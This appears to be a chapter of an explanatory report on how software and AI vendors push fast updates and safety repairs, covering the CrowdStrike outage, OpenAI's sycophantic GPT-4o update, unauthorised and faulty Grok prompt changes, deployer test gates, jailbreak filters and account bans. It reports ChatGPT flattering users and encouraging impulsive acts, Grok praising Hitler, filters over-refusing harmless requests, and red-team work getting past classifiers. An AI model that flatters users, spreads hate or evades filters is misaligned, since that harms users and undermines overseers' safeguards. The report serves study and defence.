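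CrowdStrike had delivered the flaw five months earlier in version 7.11, through its slower, staged release process. The staged release could not expose the flaw because no pattern yet triggered it. Careful testing of the program was therefore not enough to make later data files safe.

### Why withdrawing the file did not revive the machines

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that first connected after that were safe, but those that had already crashed had a copy of the file on disk. Part of the sensor loads early each time Windows starts so that it can catch malware that also starts early. A crashed machine would therefore typically restart, read the same file and crash again before it could download a replacement.

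The crash stopped the whole computer because that part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code in the kernel cannot fail and restart as an ordinary program can. Security companies accept the risk because a program in the kernel can monitor everything on the computer and is harder for malware to switch off.

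The faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, but at first someone had to repair each affected machine by hand. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes the repair, which meant starting Windows in safe mode, where only essential software loads, and deleting the file. A congressman from Mississippi pointed out that rural organisations might wait days for a technician. CrowdStrike later produced a USB disk that removed the file automatically, and on July 22 it introduced a way to repair machines without anyone touching them. By July 29, ten days after the update, the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before, which is within the normal weekly variation.

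### Was the speed necessary?

CrowdStrike defends the fast path by arguing that information about attacks goes out of date quickly. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that threats sometimes change "minute by minute". An attack on one customer can also provide a pattern that protects the rest, but only if the pattern reaches them before the attackers do, so even a few hours' delay could matter a great deal when an attack is spreading.

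The argument is much weaker for the update of July 19. It was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so waiting a few hours would probably have done customers little harm. The wait could also have been short, since the fault appeared almost at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the affected machines and had again taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. By contrast, a wait of several months would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor.

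CrowdStrike's later practice also suggests that it did not need to send every update to everyone at once. It now releases the patterns in stages, and Meyers testified that the changes had not compromised its ability to protect customers. He acknowledged that customers who choose to wait longer run a risk. CrowdStrike sends 10 to 12 updates a day, so a customer who stays one day behind is missing about that many.

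### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the bug within weeks. It made the sensor supply all 21 values and check the length of the list, and it began testing every new pattern individually. The changes to the fast path matter more, because they should also limit the damage from bugs nobody has thought of.

| | New sensor versions | Patterns before the outage | Patterns since the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
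| First recipients | CrowdStrike itself, then early adopters | All customers at once | CrowdStrike itself, then early adopters |
| Customer's choice | Latest version, or one or two behind | No control over timing | Early, with general release, later or not at all |
| Staying on one version | Possible within the limits above | Not possible | Possible, through content pinning |

CrowdStrike's staged rollout sends a file to one group of machines, or "ring", at a time. The company collects data on crashes, performance and false alarms from each ring before it moves on to a larger one or rolls the file back. The early rings have to resemble the later ones, because a fault that affects only an old hospital program will not show up on CrowdStrike's own laptops. The company also has to treat missing reports as a warning, since a machine that has crashed may be unable to report it.

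Customers can now choose which of their machines receive updates first. Meyers suggested updating test systems early and critical systems later. He said CrowdStrike could not override a customer's choice, even if a threat was serious. This gives customers control, but it also prevents CrowdStrike from pushing an urgent pattern to a customer who has opted out.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports two further changes. Content pinning lets a customer lock its machines to a particular version of the patterns. The sensor can now detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and put it into safe mode without human help. Staged rollout does not remove the need for this, because machines in the first ring still need a way to recover if an update crashes them.

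These ideas were not new. In 2007 a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, also crashed Windows machines. Representative Eric Swalwell noted at the hearing that Symantec had responded by releasing updates gradually, adding automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike already released its sensor in stages but had not applied this method to the fast path.

### What Microsoft changed

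SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft now requires companies in its Microsoft Virus Initiative, a partnership programme for makers of security software, to release updates gradually, use deployment rings and monitor the results.

Microsoft has also worked to move security software out of the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform that lets security products run in user mode, where ordinary programs run. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced its general release on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft speaks only of reducing reliance on kernel components, although Maldonado (2026) is headlined *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* ("Microsoft closes the Windows kernel to antivirus software").

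Moving security software entirely out of the kernel may not be desirable. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows expert, told the trade publication Channel Dive that a kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, whereas software in user mode can detect it only after it has started. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, added that malware in user mode would have the same powers as the software trying to stop it. CrowdStrike said in 2025 that kernel access was still critical, but promised to adopt alternatives that worked equally well.

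Microsoft had already proposed a compromise in 2024, in which a small part of the product would stay in the kernel to collect data and block attacks, and everything else, including reading new content files, would run in user mode. With that design, the faulty file would probably have crashed only the part of Falcon that read it. Windows would have kept running, perhaps with weaker protection until that part restarted. For most hospitals and airlines, temporarily weaker protection would have been much better than a crashed computer.

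### Filters and system prompts as a fast path

Customers of hosted AI models are in much the same position as Falcon customers before the outage. Pinning a model version does not hold back changes to filters or, in the vendor's own apps, to the system prompt, so a customer who pins a model and assumes the service won't change is making the same mistake as a hospital that relied on Falcon's version setting. Like CrowdStrike, AI vendors have reason to act fast, because users keep finding new ways around filters.

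The CrowdStrike bug also suggests that an AI vendor should test each new prompt or filter with every model version that customers can still pin. The sensor and the new pattern caused a crash only in combination. Similarly, a model may work well until the vendor adds an instruction that it handles badly, as happened when Anthropic tried to make Claude Code less wordy. Testing every combination takes more work as versions accumulate, which is one reason for vendors to retire old ones.

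Recovery is usually easier with a hosted model, because no faulty file is left on the customer's machine. The vendor can restore the old filter on its own servers, and the next request will go through as before. This does not undo harm already done, such as bad code that a customer has saved and used. A delivered model whose filters update automatically is closer to Falcon, because the faulty filter would be on the customer's own system.

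A bad AI update is harder to detect than a crash, because a poor answer might be due to chance. Suppose a new system prompt raises the share of bad answers from 5% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would need about 8,000 answers under each of the old and new prompts. A large vendor can collect that many quickly, though it still has to work out which answers are bad. A customer that sends 200 requests a day would need 40 days to collect the answers under the new prompt alone. Staged rollout can still limit the damage from a bad AI update, but to get the same protection, the vendor may have to wait longer between stages or measure quality much better.

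Of CrowdStrike's remedies, content pinning is the least suited to AI models. A company that refuses new Falcon patterns mainly puts itself at risk, but an AI filter often protects other people from the user, who may prefer the flawed version. Letting customers pin system prompts is easier to justify when the prompts affect only style or quality. For filters, vendors could adopt another of CrowdStrike's changes and publish release notes for each update, so that customers know when to rerun their tests.

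## Changes to ChatGPT and Grok in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both had to undo recent changes to their widely used chatbots. An OpenAI update in April made ChatGPT flatter its users. In May someone inside xAI altered the Grok chatbot's instructions without permission. In July an xAI update accidentally restored some old instructions, and Grok began to praise Hitler.

### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

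OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic: it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. Besides praising them too much, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This could harm someone in distress, and OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

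OpenAI first explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives a fuller account. Late in training, the model writes answers to prompts, several "reward signals" score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

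An example with invented scores shows how a useful signal can lead a model to flatter users if it is weighted too heavily. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.66, but at 50% the flattering answer does, at 0.75 to 0.65. Above 37.5%, training pushes the model towards flattery.

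The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of things like mathematics, programming and personality, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had only that impression as a reason to hold back the update. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

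The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings from users, and its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model trained to please users will probably get good ratings from them whether or not its advice is good. A staged rollout that relied on the same ratings would have had the same weakness, even if it were slow.

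By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI had therefore spread the fault to ChatGPT's users and removed it through the same update channel in about five days.

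OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was an expert's judgement. The second promise is more useful because a test for sycophancy will not catch other faults. It may also be harder to keep, since someone has to delay a product that is doing well on every measurement. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

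### An unauthorised change to Grok

Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. On May 14, 2025, it began answering unrelated questions by bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

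According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had bypassed its code review at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or explain how they had bypassed the review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. According to The Decoder, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February, which it attributed to a former OpenAI employee.

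If xAI's account is right, this was a very simple case of insider misuse of the update channel. People noticed it quickly because the results were so odd. An instruction that applied only to questions about a certain company or candidate could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could see each change. It would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to respond to bad answers around the clock. All three had their first serious test less than two months later.

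### Old instructions return in July

At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that feeds into the Grok bot. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 PM on July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

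The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement. According to the statement, the update accidentally added a set of old instructions to those Grok received, but did not change the language model. Staff looked for the cause with ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging, and a third told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which meant producing more hate speech in threads already full of it.

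Other instructions may also have mattered. On July 6 xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found from GitHub's records that the company removed this line on the night of July 8. PolitiFact notes that new instructions that weekend also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI's statement does not mention these changes. The worst posts came after the July 7 update, which supports xAI's explanation, but Grok may have been following both sets of instructions. xAI gave no figures from its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much each set contributed.

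The controls xAI promised in May were only partly effective. Publishing the prompt let journalists find the July 6 line and date its removal, but it apparently did not reveal the old instructions, which came from other code. Monitoring also did not lead to a quick shutdown. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and took more than three hours to switch the bot off, even if it noticed them as late as noon. The company described how it tests a new model before connecting it to Grok, but did not say whether this update had gone through the same tests. If it had not, xAI had a fast path for releasing updates without those tests, much like CrowdStrike's.

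After the July incident, xAI deleted the old instructions and replayed the threads that had triggered the problem to confirm that it was gone. xAI also said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks, but did not describe them. A more direct safeguard would be to compare the complete instructions the model receives with an approved copy and block anything that differs. This could have caught both Grok changes, if the person responsible for the May change could not also edit the approved copy. It would not have caught OpenAI's mistake, because OpenAI had approved that update.

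### Gates on the deployer's side

People using ChatGPT or Grok on X could not refuse any of these changes, but companies that built on the models through an API were less exposed to them. A developer who had pinned the November 2024 version of GPT-4o would have kept it throughout the April episode. xAI reported that the July fault affected the bot on X but no other service that used its models. A company that pins a version still has to decide when to accept the next one.

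Chishti and colleagues suggest that a deployer decide by first writing a "production contract", which lists what the model must do in a particular application and sets a measurable threshold for each item. A company that sends the model's output to another program might require all of it to be valid JSON, a text format for structured data. That rule would be unnecessary for a company that uses the same model to draft emails.

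The deployer then runs its tests for each kind of risk several times and records the results along with the model's name and the time of the run. A "compatibility gate" compares the result for each group with the contract, and a single failure stops the update until someone has reviewed it. The deployer may then rewrite its prompts, change the software around the model or use a fallback, and test again. Commercial monitoring tools can also detect that a model's behaviour has shifted, but not whether the shift matters to a particular business.

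In their small trial with Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found faults that an average score can hide. Opus 4.5 wrapped data in an extra layer of description, Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript when the task called for Python, and some models added explanations to answers meant to contain only code. The paper lists individual failures but gives no pass rates for each group, so readers cannot tell how often a gate would stop a bad update or needlessly block a good one.

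A gate also catches only the problems that someone thought to test for. Chishti and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, based on failures they expected. Programmers have standard ways to measure how much of a program their tests cover, but nobody has an equivalent for requests in ordinary language. In April 2025, OpenAI had many tests but none for sycophancy. A deployer that offers personal advice could now test for it by describing the same plan to the model twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checking whether the verdict changes.

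### An update that passes on average and fails where it matters

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers, calculate refunds and write refund records for its payment program. The shop runs 1,000 tests on its current version and on a proposed replacement. The figures are invented.

| Category | Tests | Required pass rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 600 | 85% | 528 (88%) | 564 (94%) |
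| Refund calculations | 150 | 95% | 144 (96%) | 147 (98%) |
| Keeping other customers' data private | 50 | 100% | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
| Valid refund records | 200 | 99% | 200 (100%) | 192 (96%) |
| All tests | 1,000 | None | 922 (92.2%) | 953 (95.3%) |

The new version scores 3.1 points higher overall, but the gate blocks it because 4% of its refund records are invalid. If the shop makes 5,000 refunds a day, the payment program would reject about 200 of them. A shop that looked only at the overall score would adopt the update.

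Eight failures are unlikely to be bad luck. If the new version produced only 1% invalid records, which the shop would accept, the chance of eight or more failures in 200 tests would be about one in a thousand. The old version's perfect score does not rule out a failure rate of 1.5%, which would mean 75 rejected refunds a day. A model with that rate would still pass all 200 tests about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

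The example contract in Chishti and colleagues' paper allows no invalid output, which becomes a problem as the number of tests grows. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would fail a 3,000-test gate with no allowed failures about 95% of the time. The shop would do better to decide what failure rate it can accept and choose the number of tests accordingly. It may still want to investigate every privacy failure, because one leak can do a lot of damage.

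The shop could also use the new version for everything except refund records, or have its software check each record and ask the model again if the record is invalid. If the failures are random, one retry would cut them from 4% to 0.16%, or about eight a day. But if certain kinds of order cause the failures, the retry will usually fail too.

Deployers have also lost one way to make such tests more repeatable. They could once lower the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026.

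### How long a pinned version lasts

A deployer can refuse an update only while the old version is still available. The table gives examples from the schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The end date for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

| Version | Release or version date | Last available | Lifetime | What happens to requests afterwards |
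|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | They fail |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | They fail |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
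| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 9 weeks | They go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI and Anthropic customers can usually keep a model version for at least a year. Anthropic's tentative retirement dates for its newest models also fall at least a year after launch. Google offered Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished product, not a preview, but by October 8 it was redirecting requests for that model to its successor.

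Google redirects requests to keep customers' services running, but this bypasses the gate. A deployer that missed the announcement may be using a model it has never tested. For a chatbot that recommends films, this is probably better than an outage. The online shop in the example would be safer with an error message, because its staff would know at once that something had changed. Software may also stop working despite the redirect. Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1, 2026, and warned that the newer model no longer accepted some of the older one's settings. The move from Argon to Carbon should break less, but according to Releasebot's copy of the notice, Carbon may use more computation on complex tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

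Customers cannot rely entirely on a vendor's reassurances about older models. On September 18, Google told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them "until further notice". On November 2, it gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 29 days' notice that it would redirect their requests.

Vendors retire models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic gives this reason and acknowledges the drawbacks, including that researchers can no longer study or compare the retired models. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again one day. Retirement also benefits safety by preventing customers from using a version with known flaws indefinitely.

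People who use a model through the vendor's own app usually have less say over when it is replaced than developers who use the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model again on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). Developers who used GPT-4o through the API could keep it for another 11 months.

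For deployers, the short notice matters as much as the final date. Anthropic's retirement notices in 2026 have all given about two months. A company that needs ten weeks to test a model and repair its prompts must start before the notice arrives, ideally whenever a likely replacement comes out. OpenAI makes planning a little easier by including the shutdown date in the model data its API returns, so a deployer's software can check it. But OpenAI is also phasing out its own testing service, with a shutdown date of November 30, 2026, and has told developers to move to another tool. Deployers that keep their tests on their own systems avoid having to rebuild them when they need to test a replacement model.

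Once the vendor sets a retirement date, the gate can't keep the old version in service past that date, though it can still show what needs fixing. If the replacement fails a category on the last day, the deployer has to switch off that function, do the work by hand or use another vendor's model, which would have to pass the same tests.

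## Repairing safeguards after release, and models that cannot be recalled

Some dangers of an AI model appear only after people start using it. *Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out an early plan for dealing with them. The paper gives two reasons why testing before release is not enough: testers cannot anticipate every use or attack, and a model can become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it.

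### What a vendor can prepare

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of response, from banning a single user to withdrawing the model. Each depends on work the vendor has to do in advance.

| Response | Examples | What the vendor needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | A way to identify users, including those who reach the model through another company's app |
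| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Usage monitoring, and a list of critical services to exempt |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, or stop customers fine-tuning the model | Tools that detect dangerous content, and thresholds for acting on what they find |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model's access to the web | Checks on who the customers are and what they do |
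| Shut down | Withdraw the model, and perhaps earlier versions too | Fallback systems, contracts that allow it, and staff with authority to act at any hour |

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes these measures as points on a spectrum that a vendor can combine. A company might restrict most customers to an older model while letting a hospital keep the current one.

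The preparations are mostly organisational. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down. Contracts matter too, because a guarantee of constant service could push a vendor to restore a dangerous model too early. Customers who cannot do without the service need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

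A shutdown costs the vendor money and may send its customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses could have come to depend on either. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, also three days after its release, because of a government order. None of these cases shows that a vendor would withdraw a model that banks and hospitals had used for years. The smaller measures are therefore more important, since a vendor will be more willing to change a filter than to withdraw the whole model.

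### Learning to block an attack from one example

A vendor that relies on repairs must make them before many people exploit the flaw. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a jailbreak attack a vendor must see before it can block the attack. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. Developers had been announcing stronger defences for years, and attackers had publicly broken many of them within hours.

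The researchers tested five defences against six known types of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A filter checked each prompt before the model received it. Each defence received a few successful examples of each type of jailbreak. The best defence had a language model write about 1,000 variations for each type, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and on harmless prompts. They then tested the filter on new attacks of the same types and on altered versions it had not seen.

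With only one example of each type of attack, retraining cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. Much of the reduction came from the variations. Across both tests, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers retrained the filter without variations, compared with about 1.3% when they used all of them.

The retrained filter refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before. This result probably makes the filter look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

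The study measured how many examples a repair needs, but a real vendor also needs time to test the new filter and release it. The researchers assumed that the vendor could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they acknowledged that attackers who knew how the vendor made its variations might design attacks to exploit the method. A fast repair can stop a scam that needs thousands of messages after the first hundred, but it helps less when a single answer can do serious damage, because the vendor cannot take back instructions for a weapon.

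### Newer filters and the requests they wrongly refuse

Every filter refuses some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The system also needed 23% more computing power.

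*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the old filters, which checked the request and the answer separately. Testers had found ways past those filters. The new filter checks the answer together with the request, and it saves computing power by working in two steps. The first step adds very little computation because it examines internal calculations the model has to do anyway. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough to go to a second, slower classifier.

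Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recorded a serious flaw when a single attack worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
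| Request and answer judged separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Judged together, in two steps | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two steps, starting with the internal check | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on a very small number of serious flaws. If the system were no better than the old design, testers would have been expected to find three or four such flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found a single attack that worked on all eight questions. However, nobody in the paid programme found one for the third system in the table either, and experts outside the programme later found one for that system, with considerable effort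 and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the first system's 0.38%. The new design accounts for only a small part of that difference, since their own version of the old design had a refusal rate of just 0.073%.

They measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment. Throughout December 2025, the new filter ran on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers recorded what it flagged. A vendor can use a trial like this to count false alarms before a filter blocks anyone, which is a safer use of a fast update path than CrowdStrike's in 2024.

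Even a very low error rate affects many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If its filter catches 95 of the dangerous ones and refuses 0.05% of the rest, it will refuse about 5,000 harmless requests, and about 98% of its refusals will be mistakes. At an error rate of 0.38%, it would make about 38,000 mistakes a day. A vendor with these numbers could not reasonably ban people for a single refused request.

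An imperfect filter can still make an attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the old filters. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The wide gap between the two worried the researchers, who thought attackers could probably find methods that lowered the score less.

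### How quickly Anthropic repaired Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this extra strictness a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* uses the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were.

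A vendor can deliver a repair to every user of a hosted model at once, but developing the repair can take weeks. After the June order, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the reported bypass with the government and others, and training a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, counts 19 days until the government lifted its controls. Anthropic said that rewriting the biology filter in August took "several weeks".

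Outsiders can see the benefits of these changes more easily than the costs. Anthropic published a success rate for the June filter but not how many more harmless programming requests it blocked. In August it published the fall in biology requests diverted to a weaker model, but not how many dangerous requests the looser filter missed, saying only that the filter still "generally" caught harmful ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the cybersecurity filters before and after the June repair, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both versions extremely strong.

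O'Brien and colleagues advised vendors in 2023 to agree in advance on what should trigger a response, but in June 2026 the industry still had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. For the worst cases, it promises to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A scale like this might have led to a smaller response in June, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same things.

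### What account bans achieve

Instead of changing the model, a vendor can also cut off the users who misuse it. Sometimes the vendor knows who they are, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from a state customer in 2025, but more often they hide their identities.

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how both used invented journalists or researchers to spread political messages. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The group hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence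 ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian group created seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

The ban may not have hurt the Russian operation much. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to forge leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material. The local employees had apparently written much of what the organisation published. Without ChatGPT, the operators could still have paid those employees and written their own reports.

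The information OpenAI gained was probably more useful than the ban. The operators had described their own work in the reports they asked ChatGPT to write. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that this revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI passed information to the authorities and published its findings, which could help newspapers and social networks recognise the fake organisation. An open-weight developer would have learned nothing, because it cannot see what people do with their copies. A ban also stops the vendor from observing the operation, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes leave an attacker in place for a while to learn more.

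OpenAI can see that a banned account has stopped, but not whether its owner has switched to another company's service or an open-weight model. It may also not recognise the same person in a new account. The Russian operators had already used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get round OpenAI's block on access from Russia.

Earlier cases show that some banned groups come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other AI models that generate video. It also reports that more and more of the groups OpenAI bans appear to use several models. OpenAI's June 2025 report had listed another influence operation, Storm-2035, as "recidivist". These cases include only the groups that OpenAI recognised when they returned, so they do not show what share of banned users give up.

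The size of an operation's audience is also a poor measure of a ban's success. In August 2026 OpenAI banned another group of accounts linked to Russia and judged that the campaign had reached relatively few people, but that was its reach before the ban. A better test would be to track an operation's known websites and social media accounts for several months after a ban to see whether they published less. Vendors could also compare details of banned accounts to see how many users moved from one company to another.

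### Flaws that stay in every copy

None of these measures works on an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues limited their plan to models that a developer still controls and called the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the people who most want the flaw will keep the old one. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone. If it had published the weights, people who enjoyed the flattery could still be using them.

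The safeguards are also easier to remove. Users can leave out the filters and undo trained refusals. The refusals are part of the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Someone who has the weights can train the model further and steer it back, while the vendor of a hosted model can forbid or inspect that kind of training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data might be a more lasting safeguard, because the model would have learned less for users to bring back, though a capable group could still supply the missing material.

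A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals or leaks its weights. O'Brien and colleagues imagine another scenario, in which one company's model weights leak and people use the leaked model to design attacks on a second company's hosted model. The second company cannot repair its filters fast enough and has to withdraw its model completely. How well vendors can repair their models therefore depends partly on how well they and their competitors protect their weights.

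The harm from a permanent flaw depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's tests in June 2026 included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing the weights of its Kimi models. Like the other models tested, Kimi could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. After the repair, people could still get that demonstration from Kimi, and no later update could remove this ability from saved copies. This probably mattered little, because Anthropic considered the work routine cyberdefence.

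Biology may be different, because Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic could start with a very broad filter and relax it later, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not reverse a wrong decision to publish.

### The case for weights nobody can recall

Supporters of open weights often argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do. The first question in Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks is almost the same. By this measure, publishing a model that can do no more than several existing ones adds little danger. The Kimi result supports this argument for at least one kind of cybersecurity task, but it leaves open how much risk comes from the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability.

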